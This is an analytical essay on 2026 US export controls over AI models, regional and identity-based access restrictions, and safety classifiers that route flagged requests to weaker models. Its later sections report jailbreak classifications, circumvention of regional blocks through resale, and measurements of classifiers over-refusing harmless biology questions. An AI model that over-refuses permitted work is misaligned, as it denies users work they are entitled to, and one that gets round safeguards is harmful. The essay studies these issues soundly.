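Sanctions law avoids the problem of release. During a declared national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president restrict many kinds of dealings with foreigners, including dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control, which administers most American sanctions, already uses this power to restrict some cloud-based services to Russia, and it does not need to show that a Russian customer received a copy of anything.

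However, Congress limited the power with a clause known as the Berman Amendment, which bars controls on "informational materials". A model that answers in text arguably supplies such materials. But the Treasury's exception covers only material that already exists, such as a published newspaper article, so the government could argue that it excludes a model's answer, which is generated after the customer asks.

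The Harvard essay finds other gaps. Executive Order 13873 declared an emergency over foreign threats to American information technology, but it was designed for imports and asks agencies to decide whether particular countries or persons are adversaries, so it does not suit an order about exports to all foreigners. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter, so it could not simply have copied what Commerce did. And Commerce cannot safely assume that it has the Treasury's broader reach, because its own power comes from a different statute.

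### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic and an American maker of litigation software, soon took the question to court, suing the federal government in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement.

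In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company argued that Commerce had gone beyond both the Export Control Reform Act and the president's emergency economic powers. It disputed that using a model through the cloud amounts to a release and invoked the protection for informational materials.

The case ended without an answer because Legion dropped it after Commerce lifted the controls and access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was really about whether an agency may shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process. No judge ruled on that question, so a future order could rest on the same reading of the law, and the next customer to sue would have to start again.

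### A bill to cover remote access

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Remote Access Security Act*, would remove much of the uncertainty by giving the Commerce Department power over remote access as well as exports. It defines remote access as access by a foreign person to an item under American jurisdiction "through a network connection, including the internet or a cloud computing service". The person and the item must be in different places, and the Commerce Secretary must determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

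That definition does not require a release. Unpublished weights probably count as an item under American jurisdiction. If they do, the bill would let Commerce regulate both the user in Paris and the student in Ohio, who is a foreign person outside the data centre in Virginia. The definition includes negligent access, but the bill would not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability. Commerce would have to tell two congressional committees about the risk it meant to address and the likely effects on the American economy, but it would not need their approval.

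The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. It had not become law by 18 November, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Rozenshtein treats the House vote as a sign that existing law does not cover remote use. The vote does not prove this, since legislators sometimes spell out a power that an agency already has. But BIS had itself urged Congress to pass the bill, so it will find it harder to tell a judge that it had the power all along.

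### The rule of 19 November 2026

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued an interim rule on remote access to computing power, which took effect on 19 November. The rule responds to a practice that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes: Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, especially in South-East Asia.

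The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips or servers to a data centre abroad if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. It covers any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The supplier must ask the data centre about its customers and their owners. If the centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt.

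The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines how many calculations a chip can do per second with how precise they are. National Law Review estimates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or five racks of its newer GB200 system, would exceed it. A data centre cannot avoid the threshold by dividing the work among linked sites. Centres that already provide significant computing power to the covered companies have until mid-February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Systems used only to recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt if the supplier reports the arrangement.

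The rule separately requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only approved organisations.

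Although both measures concern remote access, the November rule is very different from the June letter:

| | June letter to Anthropic | November rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs a licence | Anthropic | Suppliers of advanced chips and servers, and data centres abroad that hold them |
| What the licence covers | Providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | Hardware that provides large amounts of computing power |
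| Whose access it restricts | Every foreign person, and anyone abroad | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the listed countries or Macau |
| Use allowed without a licence | None | Computing power up to the threshold |
| Use of a data centre inside the United States | Restricted for foreign persons | Not restricted |

BIS also has a stronger legal basis in November than it had in June. An American chip in a Malaysian data centre has physically left the United States, so the bureau can attach conditions to its export. If the chip is later put to a forbidden use, BIS treats that change as a new transfer that needs a licence. But WilmerHale doubts that the statute supports the whole rule, because the rule appears to regulate the service of providing computing power, which BIS had previously said was outside the regulations.

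In explaining the rule, BIS goes further and maintains that a 2023 restriction on exporting chips "for an entity" in China has always covered chips abroad if a Chinese company was their main remote user. Morrison Foerster calls such claims about past arrangements contestable. They resemble the reasoning behind the June letter, in which Commerce also read words about transferring an item broadly enough to cover the use of a service.

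The rule affects models mainly when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. BIS explains that the data centre may then come under the restriction. An American developer that ran its model on rented servers in Malaysia and sold access to a large Chinese bank could create a licensing problem for the data centre. The same developer could serve the bank from Virginia without triggering the rule. Serving the Paris user or the Ohio student from either place would not trigger it either, even if the student were Chinese, because the rule concerns companies and not the nationality of individuals.

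When BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed entry 4E091, the control on the weights of advanced American models. The regulations now limit how much computing power a Chinese company can rent abroad, but if Commerce wanted to restrict a particular model before writing a new rule, it would probably have to send another letter.

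## Can a provider sort its users by country or citizenship?

A provider can sort its users by country fairly well with information it already has, but sorting them by citizenship requires proof of legal status, which most account holders have never given.

The June order prohibited use of Fable 5 by the foreign student in Ohio, but she looks American by almost every sign a provider can see. An American engineer whose employer has posted him to Shanghai can look Chinese. The table compares the two, assuming that she attends an American university and he works for an American company.

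| Signal | What it shows | Student in Ohio | Engineer in Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | American | Chinese |
| Billing country | Where the user's bank is | American | Could be either |
| Phone number | Which country's operator issued it | American | Could be either |
| Company ownership | Who controls the employer or institution | American | American |
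| Driver's licence | Name, age and place of issue | American | American |
| Passport | Citizenship | Foreign | American |

A correctly working geofence around the United States would admit the student and block the engineer. But Lutnick's letter restricted both, the student because of her nationality and the engineer because of his location.

### What the signals miss

An internet address identifies a connection rather than the person using it. A large company may send all its traffic through one office, so staff in five countries can appear to be in one city. When a customer's own software sends the requests, the provider sees only a server's address, which reveals nothing about the people using the software. People also travel. Anthropic offers Claude.ai only to customers who are physically in a supported region, so a subscriber from London is not allowed to use it during a week in Beijing.

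Payment details say more about where someone banks than where they are. Anthropic tells customers whose cards fail to check that the billing address matches the card's country of origin and is in a supported location. But an employer or a parent may be paying. Phone numbers have a similar weakness, because people often keep them after they move abroad. OpenAI verifies numbers by text message or, in 12 countries including India and Turkey, through WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?*

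Together, these signals give a better estimate of where someone lives than any one alone. They reveal almost nothing about citizenship, because an immigrant's address, bank and phone number are usually from the same country as her neighbours'.

Even an identity document may not show whether a user is a foreign person under the export rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept driver's licences, which citizens and foreign residents can both hold. A French passport proves French citizenship, but its holder may also be a permanent resident of the United States, whom the rules do not count as a foreign person. A provider applying those rules would have to ask for a second document. OpenAI also accepts American employment authorisation cards, which foreign students and refugees can both hold, but the law treats only the students as foreign persons because refugees are protected.

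### Country lists and ownership rules

OpenAI publishes a list of the countries and territories where customers may connect their own software to its models. It has no list of banned countries, so any place not on the published list is excluded. People who try to sign up from elsewhere get an error message, according to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* The company may also suspend accounts that use or offer its service outside the listed places.

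Anthropic has a similar list, which leaves out China and Russia. In September 2025 it added an ownership test. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations controlled by companies from places like China, wherever the organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A software firm in Singapore with a 60% Chinese parent therefore loses access, even if all its staff are Singaporean. Anthropic's reason was that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

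Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's move the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China. Anthropic's terms already excluded users in China, so the change was to exclude Chinese-owned companies in other countries as well.

Ownership is harder to check than location. A provider can look up an internet address in a moment, but company registers vary in what they record about owners, and a parent may hold its shares through several other firms. Anthropic does not explain in its announcement how it counts ownership through such a chain. If a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 60% of a startup, the Chinese company controls the startup through majority stakes, but its share of the startup's profits is only 36%.

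In November 2026, Russian news outlets reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found the policy unchanged from the May version. The rules exclude people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees anywhere, and companies controlled by people or organisations from there. Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* adds that the company rule applies regardless of an employee's citizenship. As written, the rules bar a British accountant in London who works for a Moscow company but not a Russian accountant in London who works for a British one.

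### Identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations for identification in exchange for access to its more advanced models. The document must come from a country that OpenAI supports, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) and OpenAI's help page *API Organization Verification*. This rule sorts people by the government that issued their document, which is close to sorting by nationality but not the same. A developer asked on OpenAI's forum, in the post *Organization Verification Policy*, whether a Russian document would disqualify its holder regardless of where they lived. OpenAI also accepts residence permits, so a foreigner could apparently use one from the country where they live.

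Anthropic introduced identity checks for Claude in April 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* (2026) described Claude as the first major chatbot with such checks, which is true only if OpenAI's earlier checks on developers don't count. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical, government-issued photo document and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Organisations also have to give their legal name, address and registration number.

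It is unclear how many people face these checks. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic spokesman Michael Aciman said in June that the identity provisions in the company's new privacy policy concerned a small subset of users with flagged accounts, who could use them to appeal. The help page describes a wider use, with prompts when people try certain capabilities or during routine checks. Under either description, Anthropic does not check everyone, so it could not have used these checks to carry out an order like the June one.

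By late October, some users believed that Anthropic was already sorting people by passport. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes a complaint from a Russian citizen living in New Zealand on a four-year visa, who reported paying for Claude, submitting a Russian passport when asked and immediately losing the account. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia told similar stories. All of these users were outside Russia, and Anthropic's published rules do not bar Russian citizens.

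Holders of Chinese passports reported mixed results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) describes one user who passed a check on 31 October but lost the account after a second review on 12 November, and others who kept their access. This suggests that a Chinese passport alone does not lead to a ban, though Anthropic could still be treating it as one warning sign among several. A user in Georgia reported a message from Anthropic that mentioned "a large number of signals" without identifying any. These complaints cannot show how common such bans are, because users rarely post about passing an identity check and Anthropic had published no totals by 12 November.

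### How well regional blocks have held

Regional blocks probably stop most casual users, but they have not kept out determined companies. When Anthropic introduced its ownership rule, it admitted that companies from restricted regions were still using its services, for instance through subsidiaries in other countries.

Resale was still a concern a year later. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced new rules from 12 November, and the Russian technology site iXBT describes two of them in *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* (2026). One bans reselling subscriptions through third parties and misrepresenting who will use a product built on Claude. The other bans using stolen data or false payment details to get paid features. Anthropic would not need the first rule if it could always see who its end users were.

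Anthropic reported in its filing for a stock market listing that customers it found breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.2 billion, that is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, so breaches of regional restrictions account for only part of it, but it leaves out customers whom Anthropic never caught. It also shows that strict enforcement costs the company money, which gives outsiders a reason to want an independent check on its enforcement.

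A block that some users can get around may be good enough for a company that mainly wants to avoid doing business in a country. It is much less useful for keeping a capability from a foreign intelligence service, which has the money and patience to keep trying.

### What a document check would get wrong

Suppose a model has 1,000,000 users in the United States, 50,000 of whom (5%) are foreign persons, and the government orders the provider to exclude them. Suppose also that a document check wrongly refuses 2% of eligible users and wrongly admits 1% of foreign persons.

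| Measure | Eligible users turned away (of 950,000) | Foreign persons let in (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Geofence around the United States | 0 | 50,000 |
| Document check | 19,000 | 500 |
| Shutdown for everyone | 950,000 | 0 |

The geofence is useless here because everyone is inside it. The document check stops 99% of the foreign persons and turns away only 2% of the eligible users whom a shutdown would affect. But it still wrongly refuses 19,000 people, more than a quarter of the 68,500 it refuses in all.

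That proportion depends heavily on the share of users who are foreign persons. If they made up 1% of users instead of 5%, the same check, with the same error rates, would correctly refuse 9,900 people and wrongly refuse 19,800, so two in three refusals would be mistakes.

The example also assumes that everyone submits a document. If 10% of eligible users declined or had nothing suitable to submit, another 95,000 people would lose access without any error in the check itself. People excluded this way could easily outnumber the errors made in reading documents.

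The 500 people whom the check wrongly admits matter more than 500 random errors would, because a hostile intelligence service would work to be among them, while errors among ordinary students and engineers would fall more or less at random. A document check also verifies only the person who submits the document, and someone else may later use the account.

### When one account serves many people

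The discussion so far has assumed that each account belongs to one person. When the customer is a business, the provider often sees a single account that hundreds or thousands of people use.

Anthropic sells Claude partly through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* lists the regions where each cloud offers it; in Canada, for example, only Amazon does. The region does not show who the users are. A cloud company might sell access to a software firm in Berlin, which builds a travel assistant and sells it to hotels for their guests to use. The cloud company knows the software firm, but perhaps only the hotels have seen the guests' passports.

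Anthropic deals with this mainly by contract. Its *Usage Policy* applies to customers who reach Claude through cloud companies and authorised resellers, and to the end users of products that include it. Its *Commercial Terms* require business customers and their users to follow Anthropic's policy on supported regions. These contracts extend the duty to end users but don't give Anthropic information about them. Even a full suspension can be slow to reach services that get a model through other companies. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to confirm that no managed service or secondary platform was still sending their requests to the suspended models.

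An employer with staff of many nationalities has better information about their citizenship than the provider does. In the United States, it has already seen documents showing that its workers may work there. A firm of 200 people, 30 of them foreign persons, might use a restricted model in its programming tools, its customer database and its internal search. Removing 30 names from the list of people who may open the programming tools takes minutes. Blocking those people from using the model through the database and internal search is harder, because that software may send requests to the model under the firm's own account whenever anyone runs a search. Greenberg Traurig therefore suggests that firms map which people and business units can reach a model, directly or indirectly. The licence exemption of 26 June made this work unnecessary for Mythos 5 by covering approved organisations together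 with their foreign employees.

Agents raise a further problem, because it may be unclear who the user is. Suppose that an American manager in Denver sets up an agent to maintain her company's software. A Canadian colleague in the same office asks it to fix a fault, the agent works on the problem overnight, and an Indian contractor in Mumbai reads the result in the morning. The provider could apply a nationality rule to any of three groups:

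- **The account holder.** This is the easiest rule to apply, but it lets one eligible manager open the model to a whole team of ineligible people.
- **Whoever gives the agent instructions.** This fits a concern about what people might make the model do. The company would have to record who wrote each instruction, including those that reach the agent through a shared inbox.
- **Whoever receives the output.** This fits the idea of a release in export law, since the reader is the one who learns something. But the company might have to restrict every report and file the agent produces, long after the agent has finished.

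A cautious lawyer would probably apply all three, so the agent could work only for teams whose members are all eligible. Anthropic's and OpenAI's identity checks don't resolve the question, because they verify a person or organisation once but don't check everyone who later takes part in a task.

### The costs of checking

The most obvious drawback of document checks is the loss of privacy, because they create a new store of passports and faces, while a geofence uses an internet address that the provider receives anyway. The privacy policy that Anthropic introduced on 8 July covers images of identity documents, photos or video of the user and "facial geometry templates", according to NDTV's *Why Anthropic May Ask You For Your Government ID, Biometric Data*. Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, told NDTV that collecting this data creates a significant concentration of sensitive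 information. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has raised the same concern about identity vendors in general, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*.

Anthropic says that Persona encrypts the data and may use it only for verification and preventing fraud, and that Anthropic does not train models on it. These limits reduce the risk of misuse, but the data could still be stolen, and someone whose passport scan and face have leaked can replace only the passport. The help page first says that Anthropic uses the data only to confirm who people are, but later adds its "legal and safety obligations". An order to exclude foreigners would be a legal obligation, so the second wording seems to allow Anthropic to sort people by nationality using data they gave for another reason.

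Some eligible people will not have the right document. Anthropic and OpenAI both refuse digital driver's licences and temporary paper ones, so someone waiting for a replacement card may have nothing to show. Others have a valid document that the system misreads. *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, describes a verification that locked because the software expected a different language from the one on the document. In *Organization verification “Identity rejected” after successful verification flow (solo developer)*, an independent developer reports being rejected after apparently completing every step, with no second attempt. Nobody has independently confirmed these accounts, but OpenAI says its staff cannot override a result. OpenAI lets people who fail keep the access they already had, but under an order like the one in June they would lose the model altogether, so a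 provider would need to offer a quick appeal to a human. Anthropic allows several attempts and an appeal but does not promise an answer within any set time.

Foreign staff and students face a different problem, because the check is meant to refuse them. The student in Ohio would lose a tool that her classmates could still use for the same coursework. A foreign programmer might work more slowly than colleagues in the same job and look less productive at her annual review.

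Such differences can lead to discrimination claims. American law generally forbids employers to discriminate by citizenship status in hiring and firing, except where another law or regulation requires it. A government order might therefore protect a company that kept foreign persons off a restricted model. It would give much less protection to a company that also excluded permanent residents, because the order did not cover them. Companies would still be tempted to exclude them, because they could face criminal penalties for admitting the wrong person but usually face only a complaint for wrongly refusing someone.

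### Is a narrow restriction worth the checks?

The best argument for checks is that, without them, a rule about foreigners may cut off citizens too, as happened in June when Americans also lost access to Fable 5. In the illustrative example, a document check would have let 931,000 of the 950,000 eligible users keep their access. ISACA's sponsored post raises the possibility that other developers will build identity controls into their services to avoid the same disruption.

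Anthropic denies that this was its motive. Thariq Shihipar, who works on its programming tool Claude Code, wrote in June that the new identity provisions were "unrelated to the Fable or Mythos rollout". The first checks came two months before the order, which partly supports his claim.

A provider would have to finish its checks before an emergency order arrived for them to be useful. That would mean collecting documents from a million people because a government might one day want to exclude 50,000 of them. This seems excessive for an ordinary chatbot, but it is easier to justify for a model like Mythos 5, which has few users, most of them in organisations that already know their staff.

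The argument also depends on the government wanting a narrow restriction. Lutnick's reported reply to Amodei, "That's the point", suggests that in June it did not. If so, even if Anthropic had known every user's citizenship and kept serving Americans, as the letter allowed, officials might have sent another letter that covered Americans too. Cheap and reliable checks could also make governments more willing to restrict models, because an order that affects only foreigners angers far fewer voters than one that affects everyone.

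## What happens when a model is weakened by default instead of cut off?

When a provider weakens a model by default, users keep the full model for most work, but a weaker one answers requests that a safety classifier flags. Anthropic sold Fable 5 this way from launch and made the classifiers stricter before the model returned in July. Whether this is much milder than a shutdown depends largely on how often the classifiers are wrong.

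The weaker model has its own safeguards, so Opus 4.8 might also have refused a user who asked Fable 5 in July for code to exploit a flaw in a mail server.

Anthropic has since extended the arrangement to its newer Opus models, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Opus 5.5 has separate classifiers for cyberattacks, dangerous biology, some work on building frontier language models, and distillation. Distillation attempts get no answer, while the other three kinds of request usually go to an older, weaker Opus model. If users turn off automatic switching, a flagged conversation pauses, and they can rephrase the message or send it to the weaker model themselves.

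### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

A classifier can't determine the purpose of a request with certainty, so its designers have to choose between blocking more harmless requests and allowing more harmful ones. Anthropic blocks requests that are clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities. It also blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, although it knew that this would frustrate users.

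The margin also affects how dangerous a jailbreak is. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets the model to answer requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the core harmful requests. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks many. On 30 June Anthropic classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor and said that nobody had yet found a universal one.

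A model with a wide safety margin refuses more harmless requests, so minor jailbreaks that unlock them are more common. The public therefore can't infer much about the danger from news that someone has "jailbroken" such a model. But the same trick might work on more dangerous requests, as the government feared in June.

### How often are the classifiers wrong?

Anthropic says the classifier it trained in June still misses the technique from Amazon's report in a very small share of cases, but that the model may then give information too vague to help an attacker. The company did not say how many more false alarms the classifier raises in ordinary programming. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users complained of tighter limits on coding and blocked answers to basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

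Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to early Anthropic data reported by Tech Jacks Solutions. That figure predates the retraining and includes both correct and false flags. It also averages over very different users, from novelists who might never see a fallback to virologists who might see one in almost every session.

Independent testers found large differences between subject areas. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 fall back for about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions.

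*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test from June, used 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5's classifier blocked 43 (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, and 11 of the 15 on virology. It blocked none on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics or computer security.

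Half the questions came from biology, chemistry, medicine and virology, so the 36% is not a rate for ordinary use. The estimates for each subject are also rough because they rest on only 15 questions. A classifier that wrongly flagged one security question in ten would still pass all 15 about one time in five. But all 15 school biology questions were blocked, which is unlikely if the classifier can tell a lesson from a research project. The absence of blocks on computer security questions need not contradict Vals AI's finding, since the cyber classifier may flag code and practical operations more than textbook knowledge.

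The biology result was partly deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch so that it could release Fable 5 for everything else without waiting weeks or months for a more precise classifier. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, retrained it on new examples and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks in its tests. People could then ask about symptoms or laboratory results more freely.

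Professional research questions still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic's example is that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it. Even a classifier that can separate homework from research can't reliably distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone who has learned to write like one.

By September the false alarms seem to have shifted towards cybersecurity. Anthropic's help page for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 lists biology, distillation and frontier-model development as the categories with the lowest false-alarm rates. The company charges for requests that the classifiers for these three categories refuse before any answer appears, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for such refusals in cybersecurity.

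### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a good classifier mostly flags harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful, and its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The table also shows the effect of cutting false alarms by 85% without missing any more harmful requests. The figures are illustrative.

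| Result | 2% of harmless requests flagged | 0.3% of harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 990 | 990 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 19,980 | 2,997 |
| Total flagged | 20,970 | 3,987 |
| Harmful share of all flags | About 5% | About 25% |

With the first classifier, about one in twenty flagged users asked for something harmful. A flag is therefore poor grounds for closing an account or reporting someone to the police, but it can justify an answer from a weaker model, which does little harm to an innocent user. The second classifier is much better for users, but three in four of its flags are still mistakes. Both classifiers also let ten harmful requests through.

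### Trusted access at Anthropic

When a provider blocks ambiguous requests for everyone, it also blocks them for the people who defend hospitals and banks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models were frequently refusing many defenders' requests. Trusted access is meant to solve this problem.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with about 50 organisations in April and added about 150 more in June. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 6 October, announced the project's merger with the scheme that loosened the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet for vetted security teams. All three tiers of the combined programme include Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5.

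The table compares these tiers with the two in OpenAI's Daybreak programme, as of early December. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Anthropic, usually within two days |
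| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits | Organisations | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Reviewing code, analysing malware, testing repairs | Individuals, companies and governments | OpenAI |
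| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security tests and vulnerability research | Businesses | OpenAI |

Anthropic asks for more evidence as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, an independent researcher who wants Defense Access must prove their identity and describe their work. A company's own red team, which attacks its employer's systems to test them, must also show evidence of a security programme and of the testers' skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. An organisation can have at most 75 people with Red Team Access and 25 with Specialized Access. Anthropic forbids some acts in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

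*Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested the tiers by giving Opus 5.5 ten simulated multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. With the ordinary safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. The account's access tier therefore determined whether the same model was useless or fairly capable at these attacks. But the four successes under Defense Access show that a tier meant for defensive work can let some complete attacks through.

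Vetted users also give up some privacy, because the programme normally requires them to let Anthropic retain their data to look for misuse. Some organisations have an exemption from this rule. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* describes a compromise that the company began offering large customers in November. Customers keep 30 days of prompts and answers on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software occasionally scans the data for signs of sophisticated attacks and alerts both the company and the customer, but Anthropic cannot read the data behind an alert. The customer decides how to respond. This protects trade secrets, but it helps less if the attacker is the customer or someone inside its company.

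Biologists waited longer than security teams for access to stronger models. In *Expanding support for scientists*, Anthropic told biology and chemistry researchers that they would remain limited to Opus models for now, while it worked with the US government on access to stronger ones. A later Life Sciences Verification Program offers vetted organisations Mythos with looser biology safeguards, for internal research and development.

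### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. It released the model only to vetted Daybreak participants at first, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to frustrated users and promised wider access soon, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Ordinary customers later got Astra with standard safeguards, so Daybreak membership now mainly determines how much the model refuses.

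According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on several GPT models, but normally not on GPT-6 Astra. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from Astra only within an organisation that also has Daybreak Red. GPT-6.2 Astra always requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, needs a further approval. Independent researchers normally can't apply for Red, so they have to use Astra with the same safeguards as the general public.

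Even after approval, the looser safeguards don't take effect until an administrator enables them, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also switch them on. This reduces accidental use and lets a company keep the strongest settings from most of its staff. Members may not pass their access on to customers. Anthropic also forbids this by default, but it separately approves some services in which a security firm's staff use Claude and give customers only the finished work.

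### Are foreign applicants admitted?

Both companies admit applicants from outside the United States, at least in principle. *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical global infrastructure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the organisations that joined Glasswing in June came from more than 15 countries. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* cites a Financial Times list that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. All six have close relations with the United States.

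The export order interrupted this ten days later, and the first approvals to use Mythos 5 again went only to American organisations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). A foreign member of Glasswing therefore needed the US government's consent as well as Anthropic's, and could lose access without doing anything wrong.

Anthropic has published no rule limiting its October programme to Americans. The programme accepts national identity cards, and it accepts CHECK, a British government accreditation, as proof of a testing firm's competence. But Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government, so American officials would be involved in deciding whether a French grid operator's testers could join that tier. Anthropic does not say whether those officials can veto an applicant.

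OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) promises to equip trusted defenders "everywhere". The company's help page for Daybreak lists no eligible or excluded countries. OpenAI says there that it weighs identity checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. These criteria leave the company wide discretion, and its ordinary identity check for organisations accepts only documents from supported countries. A foreign applicant therefore can't assume that good professional credentials will be enough.

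In June the US administration went further and approved the first partners for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* reports that OpenAI agreed but did not want this process to become the long-term default. Companies now make most decisions about trusted access, but the government has a formal role in Anthropic's most sensitive tier.

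### Is a downgrade the milder tool?

A downgrade is much milder than a shutdown for most users. The June order cut off everyone's access to Fable 5, while under the classifiers more than 95% of sessions ran without a fallback to a weaker model, according to Anthropic's early figure. Users who trigger a fallback usually still get an answer. But a toxicologist whose requests nearly all go to the weaker model has come close to losing the stronger one.

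Agents have more trouble with downgrades than people do, because a long task gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake. If an agent sends 200 requests during a task and each has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the agent has only about a 2% chance of finishing without an interruption. With a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the chance rises to about 55%. In practice, false alarms cluster by subject, so an agent designing a website might never trigger one, while an agent repairing login software might trigger several in an hour.

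An interruption can do more harm than a weaker answer in a chat. In the June test of 120 questions, a block in Anthropic's programming tool appeared as an error. The test's write-up warns that one such error could halt a whole session in which several agents work together. If customers connect their own software to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 without setting up a fallback, a blocked request returns the standard web code for success, with a separate note of why the model stopped. Software that checks only the code could treat a missing answer as finished work.

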